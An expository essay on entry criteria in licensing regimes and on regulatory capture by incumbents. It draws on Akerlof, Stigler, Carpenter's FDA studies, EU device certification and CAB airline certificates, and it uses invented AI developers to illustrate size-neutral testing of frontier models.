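# Entry Criteria in Licensing Regimes and Regulatory Capture by Incumbents

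## Entry tests, the reasons for them, and what regulatory capture means

An entry criterion is a condition that a firm, person or product must meet before it may lawfully operate, be sold or be recognised. Doctors pass examinations before they treat patients, airlines satisfy an aviation authority before they carry passengers, and drug makers submit trial results before they sell a new medicine. Governments justify these criteria as protecting the public. The criteria also shield firms and professions already in the market (incumbents) from those trying to enter it (entrants), so incumbents have a reason to influence the criteria. When they succeed at the public's expense, economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. Legislators now face the same problem with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability.

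### What each kind of test forbids

People use the word "licence" for arrangements that vary widely in strictness. The surest way to tell them apart is to look at what each one forbids people to do without it.

| Arrangement | What the authority checks | What someone without it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity and basic details, not quality | Operate without appearing on the list |
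| Certification | Competence or quality, against a standard | Use the protected title or mark; the work itself stays open to all |
| Licensing | The fitness of a person or firm | Do the work at all |
| Product approval | Evidence about one product | Sell or use that product; the maker may still sell others |
| Accreditation | The competence of a school, laboratory or evaluator | Supply training or test results that other rules will accept |

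Firm C is an invented small AI developer, and the larger Firms A and B that appear below are also invented. Under registration, Firm C only has to file a form to operate. Under certification, it can sell an uncertified model to any customer willing to accept the risk. Under licensing, it cannot operate until it passes the entry test. Under approval regulation, it can operate, but no one may sell or use its model until a regulator accepts evidence about the model.

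Accreditation often forbids nothing by itself but restricts entry through another rule, such as one that allows only graduates of accredited schools to take the licensing examination. Whoever accredits the schools then influences how many people can apply.

### Why require a test at all

The standard economic case for entry tests starts from buyers who cannot judge what they are buying. Akerlof (1970) analyzed this problem for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Sellers know whether their cars are good, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. At that price, owners of good cars keep them, which lowers the average quality. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw.

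In Akerlof's numerical version, the market disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only cars they value at less than *p*, which have an average quality of *p*/2. Buyers value the average car on offer at three-quarters of *p*, so nobody buys.

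In the same example, suppose that licensing is introduced and an inspector who can measure quality bans every car below 2/3, which removes the worst third. At a price of 2, all the remaining owners will sell, the average quality of their cars is 4/3, and buyers value such a car at exactly 2. Trade resumes and yields about 89 percent of the gains that full information would bring. If the owners of the best cars instead set the standard at 1.5, and buyers have enough money to bid the price up to what a car is worth to them, the price rises to about 2.63. Every owner who passes is better off than under the lower standard, but three-quarters of the cars are now off the market, and the total gain drops to about 44 percent of the full-information figure.

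Hayne Leland, in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), reached both conclusions in a more general model: a minimum standard raises welfare in a number of cases, and a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Raising the standard improves the average quality of the services still on sale but removes some cheap services that buyers would have valued above their cost, so welfare can rise or fall. According to the Healthcare Economist blog's summary of the model, licensing helps most where buyers care a great deal about quality, demand responds little to price, and quality is cheap to supply. Medicine probably does not meet the last condition. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the lemons problem is general but denied that it justifies a minimum standard by itself.

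The argument also depends on an inspector being able to see what buyers cannot. This assumption is reasonable for brakes but much less so for a technology that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

Even with a good inspector, buyers' ignorance is a better argument for certification than for a ban, because a buyer who can read a certificate can decide for herself whether to choose the cheaper uncertified option. The argument for a ban is stronger when third parties can be harmed. A passenger can choose a careful airline, but the people living under the flight path have no say in her choice, and certification gives them no way to avoid the risk. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Andrei Shleifer, an economist who has also written about the costs of entry regulation, argues that markets historically did not clean up air and water by themselves.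 He adds that courts often failed to correct this because firms could afford better lawyers than the people they harmed.

### Stigler's argument

Akerlof remarked in passing that institutions that arise to deal with uncertain quality can concentrate power and cause harm of their own. A year later George Stigler, a Chicago economist who went on to win a Nobel Prize, made the power of incumbents his main subject in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a good that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes and money.

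Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which an industry can try to use to get cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter makers would like to suppress margarine), or fixed prices. Industries strong enough to get cash commonly ask for something else, and Stigler explains this by arguing that a subsidy attracts new firms, which then claim a share. His example was the American system of quotas on imported oil. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, and by his reckoning $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry just as well, but the existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every newcomer to refining. He expects an industry to prefer cash only where its supply can hardly expand, so that few newcomers will appear.

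Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to about $25 each, which hardly justifies the effort of learning how import quotas work. Even informed voters can't easily act on what they know, because elections are infrequent and bundle every issue together. A refiner with millions at stake will certainly make the effort. The industry can then offer a political party the votes and resources it needs, and the resources may be campaign contributions, fund-raising or jobs for party workers. A legislator who turns down ten large industries gets little gratitude from the public and faces ten determined opponents at the next election. Having few firms also helps an industry, because every firm would like the others to pay for the lobbying, and Stigler conjectured that a concentrated industry suffers less from this free-riding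 than a scattered one.

From these steps he drew the general hypothesis that any industry or occupation with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. His broader claim, which became famous, was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit.

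Regulation can favor small firms over large ones. Stigler pointed out that in an unregulated market, a firm's influence over price and output matches its share of production. But politicians also consider a firm's political strength, and small firms have more political strength than their output would suggest. In the second half of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received oil quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil consumption, and the percentage fell as refineries grew, to 3.8 percent for the largest class. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many firms. A rule that protects incumbents may therefore protect small firms from large and efficient rivals.

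*Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) put the argument into mathematical form and softened its conclusion. In the model, the regulator seeks political support from both producers and consumers. Higher prices gain support from producers and lose it among consumers, so the regulator raises the price only until the two effects balance at the margin. That price is below the one a monopolist would choose. At the monopoly price, a further small increase would add nothing to profit and so gain no support from producers, but it would still lose support among consumers. The dominant group therefore gets less than it wants, because the regulator must also limit opposition. Applied to entry, the same reasoning would predict partial restrictions that change with the relative strength of the groups on either side.

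### How much of the theory survives

Stigler's own evidence was modest. He found that in the early 1930s American states set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where roads were good. For occupational licensing, he compared when states first regulated various trades. Larger and more urban occupations tended to be licensed earlier, but more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

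Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that both patterns also fit a more innocent explanation. States with long railway hauls may simply be thinly populated, so that heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Licensing may have come first where many people bought a service and had most to gain from a check on its quality. In a separate essay for ProMarket, the Stigler Center's online magazine, Cary Coglianese added two historical difficulties for Stigler's theory. The United States dismantled much of its control over entry and prices in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications within about a decade of Stigler's article. Over roughly the same period, it built up extensive consumer and environmental regulation, which is hard to describe as something the regulated industries acquired for themselves.

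Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is blunter. Writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he calls the "as a rule" claim false, "even a kind of fairy tale", and gives examples from his time in government. One is the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which car makers strenuously opposed and which officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. As a former regulator, Sunstein is not a disinterested witness on whether regulators serve the public, but his examples are real and numerous. They are weaker evidence against the narrower hypothesis about entry. As the political scientist Daniel Carpenter notes in the same collection, Stigler had in mind regimes such as trucking permits and occupational licences, and a camera mandate is a different sort of rule. Sunstein himself grants that licensing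 fits Stigler's hypothesis.

In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, the historian William Novak (2014) argues that earlier generations knew well that private interests corrupt public institutions, and that many progressive reforms aimed to control that influence. He objects to the usual story about capture theory, in which naive reformers built agencies and economists later discovered their flaws.

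Perhaps the most useful revision came from Peltzman, who had been Stigler's student. Fifty years later, he separated the creation of a regulatory body from its later operation. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he wrote that industries often, perhaps mainly, fight new regulation, but once they have lost, they usually play a prominent part in what the agency does. If he is right, an industry's opposition to a law when it passed is weak evidence of who will influence the entry test ten years later.

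### What would count as proof of capture

In a 1975 note, Stigler told researchers that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". By this reasoning, if a rule benefits incumbents, one may infer that somebody designed it to. Carpenter regards this as a plain logical error, and the history of drug regulation supports him. In the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, he recounts that the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 raised the cost of entering the industry, yet the established companies that stood to benefit most fought both. An honest regulator can also end up favouring large or old firms without pressure from anyone.

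Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore define capture by its cause as well as its result. Regulation is captured when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Anyone who alleges capture should do the following:

1. State what the public interest requires, in terms definite enough that evidence or argument could prove the statement wrong.
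2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. In an interview with ProMarket, Carpenter suggested getting around this by asking whether policy has departed from the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld.

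In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more inclined it will be to take the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and does not show what the commission did.

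Most allegations of capture fail the third requirement, which is to show the industry's intent and action. Once large textile firms had complied with the limits on cotton dust in factories, they stopped pressing for changes to the rule, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia or broad public support for the limits would have produced the same behavior. They are unsure about the industry's intent and action even with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture.

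This standard is demanding, and its proponents accept that it will miss some real cases, since firms rarely write down that they intend to harm the public. The proponents think that finding capture where there is none is a more common mistake, and there is some reason to agree. Susan Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, drew on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration to argue that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they fail to get what they want from a rule. An accusation of capture may therefore mostly reflect the accuser's loss. Still, a case that falls short of the standard remains open and does not clear the firms involved.

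Capture also varies in degree. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or replaced entirely. Evidence that an industry has distorted an entry test is therefore not enough by itself to justify abolishing the test.

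### Capture that raises barriers and capture that lowers standards

Stigler worried about incumbents who make entry harder. Carpenter and Moss point out that an industry can also capture a regulator to be regulated less, which they call corrosive capture. The firms get safety rules weakened, inspections relaxed, or a lenient authority put in charge. Carpenter and Moss cite the federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, declared state mortgage laws inapplicable to the banks they supervised. In their view, most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are corrosive. Corrosive capture is also easier to organise, because every firm in an industry gains from lower costs, while a higher barrier tends to help some firms at the expense of others.

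Needless entry barriers and weakened safety rules call for opposite remedies. Repealing a needless barrier lets entrants in, but repealing a safety rule that lobbyists have already weakened gives them the rest of what they wanted. The public may need a stronger rule instead.

A single request can be hard to classify. Suppose an industry association asks the government to exempt small developers from a safety test. The exemption removes a barrier if the test served no purpose for those firms, but it removes a protection if their products are as dangerous as anyone else's. Telling which is the case requires some knowledge of the risk, beyond the text of the request.

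### What size-neutral means

An entry test is size-neutral when its demands and outcomes depend on the risk of the activity, not on the applicant's size, age or connections. Two other ideas of fairness sound similar but lead to different results. One is to apply the same rule to everyone, and the other is to make compliance cost every firm the same share of its revenue. The three invented developers illustrate the difference, with all figures covering 36 months.

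| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40bn | $900m | $30m |
| AI spending | $30bn | $2bn | $300m |
| A $5m test, as a share of revenue | 0.0125% | 0.56% | 16.7% |
| A test budget of 0.1% of revenue | $40m | $900,000 | $30,000 |

A compulsory $5 million evaluation applies equally to all three firms, but Firm A can easily afford it and Firm C may have to give up. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, describes real cases of this kind. American drug approval has high fixed costs that large, established companies bear far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. If the price of the evaluation keeps Firm C out when its model is no more dangerous than Firm A's, the test is not size-neutral.

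Charging each firm 0.1 percent of revenue equalises the burden but can raise too little to examine a dangerous model properly. If a proper examination costs $5 million, Firm C's $30,000 pays for almost none of it, and the company's low sales do not protect the people its model might harm. The fee also depends heavily on whether the percentage applies to revenue or to something else. Firm C spends ten times its revenue on AI, so 0.1 percent of its AI spending would be $300,000.

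A size-neutral test sets its requirements according to the model. If Firm C has built a system that can help someone design a pathogen, and Firm A wants to release one that sorts customer complaints, Firm C faces the harder test. If both firms submit systems that can help design a pathogen, both must meet the same safety standard, and public authorities may have to find a way to make proving it affordable for Firm C. A clause that admitted Firm A's system untested because it was already on sale when the law passed would fail the definition, because such grandfathering bases admission on when a system reached the market.

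## Why an uncaptured test can still favour large and early firms

An entry test can favour large firms even when the regulator is honest and nobody has tried to influence it. If a requirement costs every applicant about the same, it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget. Review takes time, and a firm with other products to sell has income while it waits. Regulators also get to know the firms that apply often, and may decide on their applications sooner. Large firms doing better under a test therefore does not prove capture.

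### What fixed costs and delay do to a small firm

Suppose a law requires each of the three invented AI developers to spend $5 million a year on tests, paperwork and compliance staff, or $15 million over 36 months, and the regulator takes six months to review a model that is ready for sale. Firm A has many products, so the review delays only a tenth of its business. It delays half of Firm B's business and all of Firm C's. During the review, each firm keeps paying for the staff and computers behind the delayed model.

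| Over 36 months | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15m compliance cost, as a share of revenue | 0.04% | 1.7% | 50% |
| The same cost, as a share of AI spending | 0.05% | 0.75% | 5% |
| Spending on the waiting business during a six-month delay | $500m | $167m | $50m |
| Compliance and delay together, as a share of AI spending | 1.7% | 9.1% | 21.7% |

As a share of revenue, the compliance cost is more than 1,300 times as large for Firm C as for Firm A. As a share of AI spending, it is 100 times as large. Opponents of the law would naturally quote Firm C's cost as 50 percent of revenue, while supporters would quote it as 5 percent of AI spending, and both would be right. Spending is probably the better guide for a young developer. Firm C is funded by investors and already spends ten times its revenue, so the cost would be unwelcome but unlikely to close the firm. A company that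 had to pay its bills out of sales would struggle to survive a charge of half its revenue.

The delay costs Firm C more than three times as much as compliance does. This estimate is high because engineers can do useful work on the next model while they wait, but it also leaves out postponed sales. Firm A loses ten times as many dollars as Firm C, so a large company may object just as strongly to a slow regulator. But Firm A can pay for the wait out of its other products, while Firm C has to ask investors for another $50 million when it has nothing to sell.

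In medicine, too, delay can cost a company far more than the regulator's fees. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) quotes a news report of a 1992 estimate by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that companies might earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug was on the market. In the 2004 fiscal year, the FDA charged $573,500 to review a new drug application with clinical data, which is less than two days of those earnings. On these figures, a fee waiver would help a small firm much less than a faster decision.

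Gathering the evidence is expensive as well. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly early-stage medical device makers, who put the average cost of FDA requirements at $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. He also found that after the FDA moved some established device types, such as soft contact lenses, from the high-risk class to the moderate one, entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600 percent compared with similar devices that were not moved. The largest gains in innovation came from small firms and firms with little regulatory experience.

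The 600 percent figure sounds more dramatic than it is because very few firms had been entering. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, put the rise at 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5. Only about 30 percent of those added devices came from new entrants, so the heavier test had evidently been holding back established firms too. Rogers found no significant rise in serious injuries and malfunctions after these changes, but doctors had used the devices for years, so the result is little evidence of how much testing a new technology needs.

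### A regulator that learns

Fixed costs and delay would burden small firms even if the regulator treated every application identically. A neutral regulator may not do so. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) used a mathematical model of drug approval to show that large and old firms would still get better decisions if all firms had the same political influence and made products of the same quality.

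The regulator in the model does not know how dangerous a new drug is and learns from trial results. By time *t* the trials have revealed an amount of harm

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger, *z* is random noise and σ sets how strong the noise is. From these results the regulator forms an estimate of μ, and its uncertainty about that estimate shrinks as the review goes on.

Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and Carpenter assumes that a later recall can't repair the damage. The regulator therefore treats approval as irreversible, which makes it worth waiting for more information. But waiting creates political pressure from patients who need the drug, both on the regulator and on the politicians above it. Carpenter writes the payoff from satisfying them as *A*.

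If the regulator knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug for which μ was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Since it has only an estimate, it requires that estimate to be somewhat below δA. This safety margin is wide at first and narrows as uncertainty falls. The regulator almost never approves even a good drug immediately, and the wait is hardest on firms with little money. Reducing the regulator's initial uncertainty tends to shorten the review.

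A history of past applications can favour large and early firms even when the regulator is not captured. Carpenter supposes that a drug's danger depends partly on the drug and partly on how carefully the firm works. He measures the regulator's uncertainty about each part as a variance. For the firm's part, he sets this at 1 if the regulator has never dealt with the firm, and it falls to 1/(1 + *M*) after *M* approved products, with no others pending. If the variance of the drug's own part is also 1, the total is 2 for a newcomer and 1.1 for a firm with nine approved products. Even if the two firms are equally careful and their drugs equally safe, the regulator will on average take longer over the newcomer's drug.

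The regulator may even approve a drug from a familiar firm with a slightly poor safety record before an identical drug from an unknown firm. A poor record raises the estimated danger, but familiarity reduces the margin the regulator requires, and in a short review the smaller margin can matter more. As trial results accumulate, the benefit of familiarity fades faster than the penalty for the poor record.

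Pressure from patients favours early firms. Carpenter assumes that patients stop lobbying once they have a drug that works for them, even if a better one is on the way. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures half of them, approving it satisfies 50,000 people. A second drug that cures 80 percent of patients would satisfy only 40,000 of those who remain, so the regulator has less reason to hurry, even though the second drug is better. This calculation leaves out the regulator's expectations about drugs still in development, which the full model includes. The first firm's advantage disappears if the improvement is large enough. If the first drug cured 10 percent and the second 90 percent, the second would satisfy 81,000 people and the regulator would approve it sooner than the first.

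Large companies can often afford to enter a new market first, so a rule that favours early entrants tends to help them even though it ignores size. Political influence can add to this advantage. In the version of Carpenter's model where a firm's influence raises the payoff from approving its drug, early entry is worth more to influential firms. Evidence that familiarity shapes an agency's decisions therefore does not rule out capture, since both may affect the same agency.

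Researchers can use the model to help distinguish these explanations from capture. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, the apparent effect of a firm's size should shrink once researchers account for its past applications. If patient pressure protects early entrants, that protection should vary with how well patients, not companies, are organised.

### What the drug approval records show

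*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these predictions on 766 new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. Most earlier studies looked only at approved drugs. This one also included drugs that the FDA had judged inadequate or not yet decided on, and drugs that their makers had withdrawn. Adding these roughly doubled the estimated effect of firm size on review time.

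Around the average, a company with $5.8 billion in annual sales waited about two months less than one with $2.1 billion. A company with about six more past submissions, one standard deviation in the sample, waited about three months less. Accounting for past submissions removed roughly 30 percent of the apparent advantage of size, and accounting for mergers as well removed up to 55 percent. The researchers count mergers as familiarity because a merged company combines two histories that the regulator already knows. That is a generous reading, since a merger may change much else about a company.

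They found little sign that political influence explained the rest. Lobbying spending was associated with faster approval in some of their tests, but the link mostly disappeared once they accounted for past submissions. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute directly to American election campaigns, waited about two months less than domestic ones. Older companies waited longer, by about three months for every 51 years of age. A captured agency would presumably do the opposite and favour old domestic firms.

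This evidence against capture has gaps. The researchers had lobbying figures only from 1997 onwards and used them as a proxy for the whole period. They also looked only at the final review, and accept that companies may exert influence earlier, through the rules for clinical trials or by making rivals expect a long delay. Their explanation also fits recent decades less well. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. For drugs submitted after that, the estimated effect of past submissions was half as large, and company size still had an effect that familiarity did not explain.

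It is also unclear whether the FDA learns to trust a company's work or the company learns how to write an application that the FDA will accept. Carpenter and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because past submissions mattered more for merged companies. A merger leaves a company's regulatory staff in place, but the FDA has to get to know the new organisation. They concede that the point is not settled. It matters in practice because a newcomer can learn what the regulator wants from a published guide but cannot get a track record from one.

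The same study's evidence on early entrants was weaker. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for broad disease categories. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) gives firmer support. It analysed 1,080 drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 and found that later entrants waited longer throughout the period. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the order of entry added 3.6 months to the expected approval time. The extra wait depended heavily on characteristics of the disease and hardly on those of the firm, which fits pressure from patients better than pressure from companies. However, the sample included only drugs that eventually won approval, and the study of 766 drugs had shown that this restriction can substantially alter an estimate.

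### Whose good products the regulator turns away

Regulators make mistakes as well as causing delays, and the mistakes may not affect all companies equally. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run further tests before it applies. Each test costs a small or inexperienced company more, so a small company with a doubtful product is tempted to skip the next test and apply at once. The regulator knows this and rejects more of the products that small companies submit after brief testing, including some good ones. A small company with a good product can overcome the suspicion only by paying for more tests.

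After long testing, the regulator favours small companies instead. A small company that has paid for expensive trials probably believes in its product, so the regulator is readier to accept it. Persistence is weaker evidence from a large company, because testing costs it little, so wrongful rejections become more common among large companies. Bad products from large companies are more likely to be approved after short testing, and those from small companies after long testing.

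Carpenter and Ting could test only the predictions about wrongful approvals, because nobody has a list of good drugs that regulators everywhere rejected. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious new warnings that the FDA later added to the label. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether each had later left the market in another developed country. Among larger companies whose drugs had spent a long time in development, the more experienced ones had fewer of these apparent mistakes, as the model implies. The opposite pattern after short development was statistically clear only in a group of 18 drugs. The model's implication that regulators wrongly reject small firms' briefly tested products is plausible, but no one has confirmed it with data.

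### Why the first device waits longer

Being early is not always an advantage. Ariel Dora Stern, an economist then at Harvard Business School, found the reverse of the drug pattern in medical devices. Her sample covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) reports that the pioneer in a category spent 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in review than the devices that followed it. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs the pioneer the equivalent of at least 7 percent of its total spending on getting a high-risk device approved and on sale. Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news article on her research, puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of average spending of $94 million.

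Stern found that technological novelty had little to do with the delay. Many of the slow reviews involved technologies the FDA already knew, used in a new category of product. The difficulty was deciding what would count as adequate evidence. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, an account of a talk Stern gave there, the FDA was unsure how to assess different kinds of study, and companies were unsure what data to collect. After the FDA published formal guidance for nine devices, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months.

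Nine devices are a small sample, and the FDA chose when to write the guidance. It may have written it only after learning how to judge the product, in which case later reviews would have become faster anyway. Still, the explanation accounts well for the contrast with drugs. Drugs are fairly similar products, and the FDA has regulated them for decades, so even the first drug for a disease can follow a known path through clinical trials. Pressure from untreated patients can then speed up its review. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and regulators find it hard to write general rules for testing them. The maker of the first device in a category has to work out the test with the regulator, and its competitors benefit from that test without having helped develop it.

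Whether early firms gain or lose may therefore depend largely on whether a settled method of testing exists when they apply. Large firms can have an advantage in both cases. With drugs, they can afford to enter early and get the faster review, and with devices, they can afford the delay that pioneers face. Stern found that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the new ones, according to Fierce Biotech. The Smith School of Business reports that the share of firms short of finance was between 25 and 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. These figures are consistent with delay deterring small firms from going first, though small firms may also avoid new categories because inventing a product is expensive.

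### When there are too few certifiers

Device makers in the European Union face another source of delay. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, and a companion law for diagnostic tests required stronger clinical evidence and moved many existing products into higher-risk classes. Makers of the riskier devices need a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation authorised to assess whether devices meet the rules. Fewer of these bodies qualified under the new laws, just as their workload rose.

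Small manufacturers have complained loudly about the result, but the survey evidence is more mixed than their complaints suggest. In a November 2026 review in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev reproduce a table comparing large companies with small and medium-sized ones, using figures from a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association.

| Median time reported, in months | Large | Small and medium-sized |
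|---|---|---|
| Medical devices: wait before the technical review | 6 | 3 |
| Medical devices: technical review | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| Diagnostic tests: wait before the technical review | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Diagnostic tests: technical review | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Diagnostic tests: wait before the review of the quality system | 5.4 | 8.8 |

Smaller firms waited much longer for the review of their quality systems for diagnostic tests, but for medical devices they reached the technical review sooner than large firms did. Their technical reviews took slightly longer. Azamatov and colleagues suggest that the completeness of a firm's file and the depth of its clinical evidence explain the differences better than size itself. The survey gives an average total of 19 to 22 months for medical devices, but the separate stages for a large company's technical review add up to about 24, an unexplained difference. Medians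 do not add up exactly and the samples differ, so the totals are best treated as approximate.

Even if small firms wait no longer than large ones, the same wait may harm them more, as it does Firm C. A survey of this kind would also miss the worst cases, because it was voluntary and covered manufacturers that had certificates or applications in progress. It leaves out small firms that looked at the cost and never applied. Opinion surveys are even less informative about the effect of firm size. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* cites one in which 81 percent of respondents found the law challenging, but large firms could find it challenging too.

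Few outcomes have been measured. Azamatov and colleagues report that the industry has consolidated while the rules have tightened, and that small and medium-sized firms still make up about 95 percent of its companies. They found no study that separates the effect of the law from other causes of consolidation, such as the advantage large firms get from selling equipment and services together, and no public data linking the time a device spends in certification to its revenue. Their view that the shortage of notified bodies benefits larger firms is reasonable, but it rests on reasoning about how the shortage would affect firms and on what manufacturers report.

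The transitional rules give established firms an advantage however long the wait for assessment. Devices certified under the old law may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if the maker applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed a contract with a notified body by that September. Their makers can keep earning money from them during the assessment. A newcomer with a similar device cannot sell it until it is certified, and has to compete with the makers of older products for the notified bodies' time. Legislators had a good reason for the extension, since hospitals would otherwise have run short of devices, and it protects small established firms as well as large ones.

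In May 2026 the European Commission set maximum times for each stage of the assessment, which will apply from February 2027. The limits are 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 days to audit the quality system, 90 days to assess the technical documents and 20 days to decide and issue the certificate. The total is 260 days if the stages run in sequence, excluding the limited interruptions the regulation allows. However, the limits do not add assessors, and the first years will coincide with the rush to recertify older devices. From January 2028 every notified body must also publish the share of assessments it completes on time, along with the median duration and cost. Europe will then have figures that do not come from manufacturers, but medians alone will not show whether small firms wait longer than large ones or how many firms never applied.

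## Proof of public need and the right of rivals to object

Some entry tests protect existing suppliers by design. Under a need test, an applicant must prove both that it is competent and that the public needs another supplier. Existing suppliers can usually object, and the regulator may count the business they expect to lose as a reason to refuse. American governments have applied need tests to airlines, banks and hospitals. The best evidence comes from airlines, because Congress dropped the test in 1978 after forty years and some flights were never subject to it.

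### How an application proceeds

From 1938 to 1978, an airline that wanted to fly between American states needed a certificate from the federal Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) naming the places it could serve. An application went through these steps:

1. The applicant filed for a route and had to prove two things. It had to be "fit, willing and able" to run the service, and the "public convenience and necessity" had to require that service. The burden of proof lay on the applicant, as Ascik (1978), in *Airline Deregulation*, a briefing for the Heritage Foundation think tank, explains.
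2. Any interested person could file a protest, including an airline already flying the route.
3. A hearing examiner took evidence, and the Board's members then reviewed the case.
4. The Board considered whether the route had room for another airline. Even an established national airline had to show that its arrival would not harm the one already there, according to Borenstein and Rose (2013), in *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?*
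5. The Board granted the certificate, refused it, or attached conditions such as a compulsory stop along the way.

The hearings could be very long. A case about admitting freight airlines took 65 days of hearings and produced some 30,000 pages of testimony and exhibits. The Board decided it in 1949, about three years after most of the applicants had filed. Small applicants got much the same procedure. The encyclopedia article *Civil Aeronautics Board* describes the 1975 case of Munz Northern, an Alaskan company with six aircraft that each carried ten people or fewer. The deliberations fill 32 pages of the Board's reports.

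When regulators ask whether the market has room for another firm, an applicant's strengths can count against it. Suppose Firm C, the smallest of the three invented AI developers, applies to sell a model at half the price that Firms A and B charge. It expects to win customers who now pay A and B $30 million a year and would pay C $15 million. At the hearing, A and B can present the whole $30 million as harm, although customers would save half of it. A smaller discount would have made the harm look smaller. A and B also keep selling while the hearings last.

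### Forty years without a new trunk airline

When the system began in 1938, sixteen trunk airlines, which flew the main national routes, received permanent certificates for their existing networks without having to prove need. The industry had wanted the law. Levine, a former CAB attorney, reports in the 1976 article *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* that a lawyer for the airlines' trade association drafted it.

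Travel on CAB-regulated airlines grew about 230-fold between 1939 and 1974, according to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by Congress's auditors. Over roughly the same period, mergers reduced the trunk airlines to 11, and the Board admitted no new ones. Borenstein and Rose report that in 1958, 23 of the hundred busiest city pairs were effectively monopolies and another 57 were effectively shared by two airlines.

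Ascik writes that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950 and that none had received one, but he does not name a source for the count. Other accounts often say that the Board turned down 79 applications, but the figure is safer as an approximate count of unsuccessful applicants, because the Board could stop an application without ruling on it. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, asked to fly across the country for $79. The Board gave the case low priority on the ground that it duplicated existing service, then dismissed it under a rule that cancelled any application left unheard for three years. Levine, who worked at the Board around that time, had calculated with an airline economist that World would earn 30 to 40 percent on its investment with its planes only two-thirds to three-quarters full. A few years later the Board refused to hold any hearings on new routes,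 a policy that Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* calls a "route moratorium".

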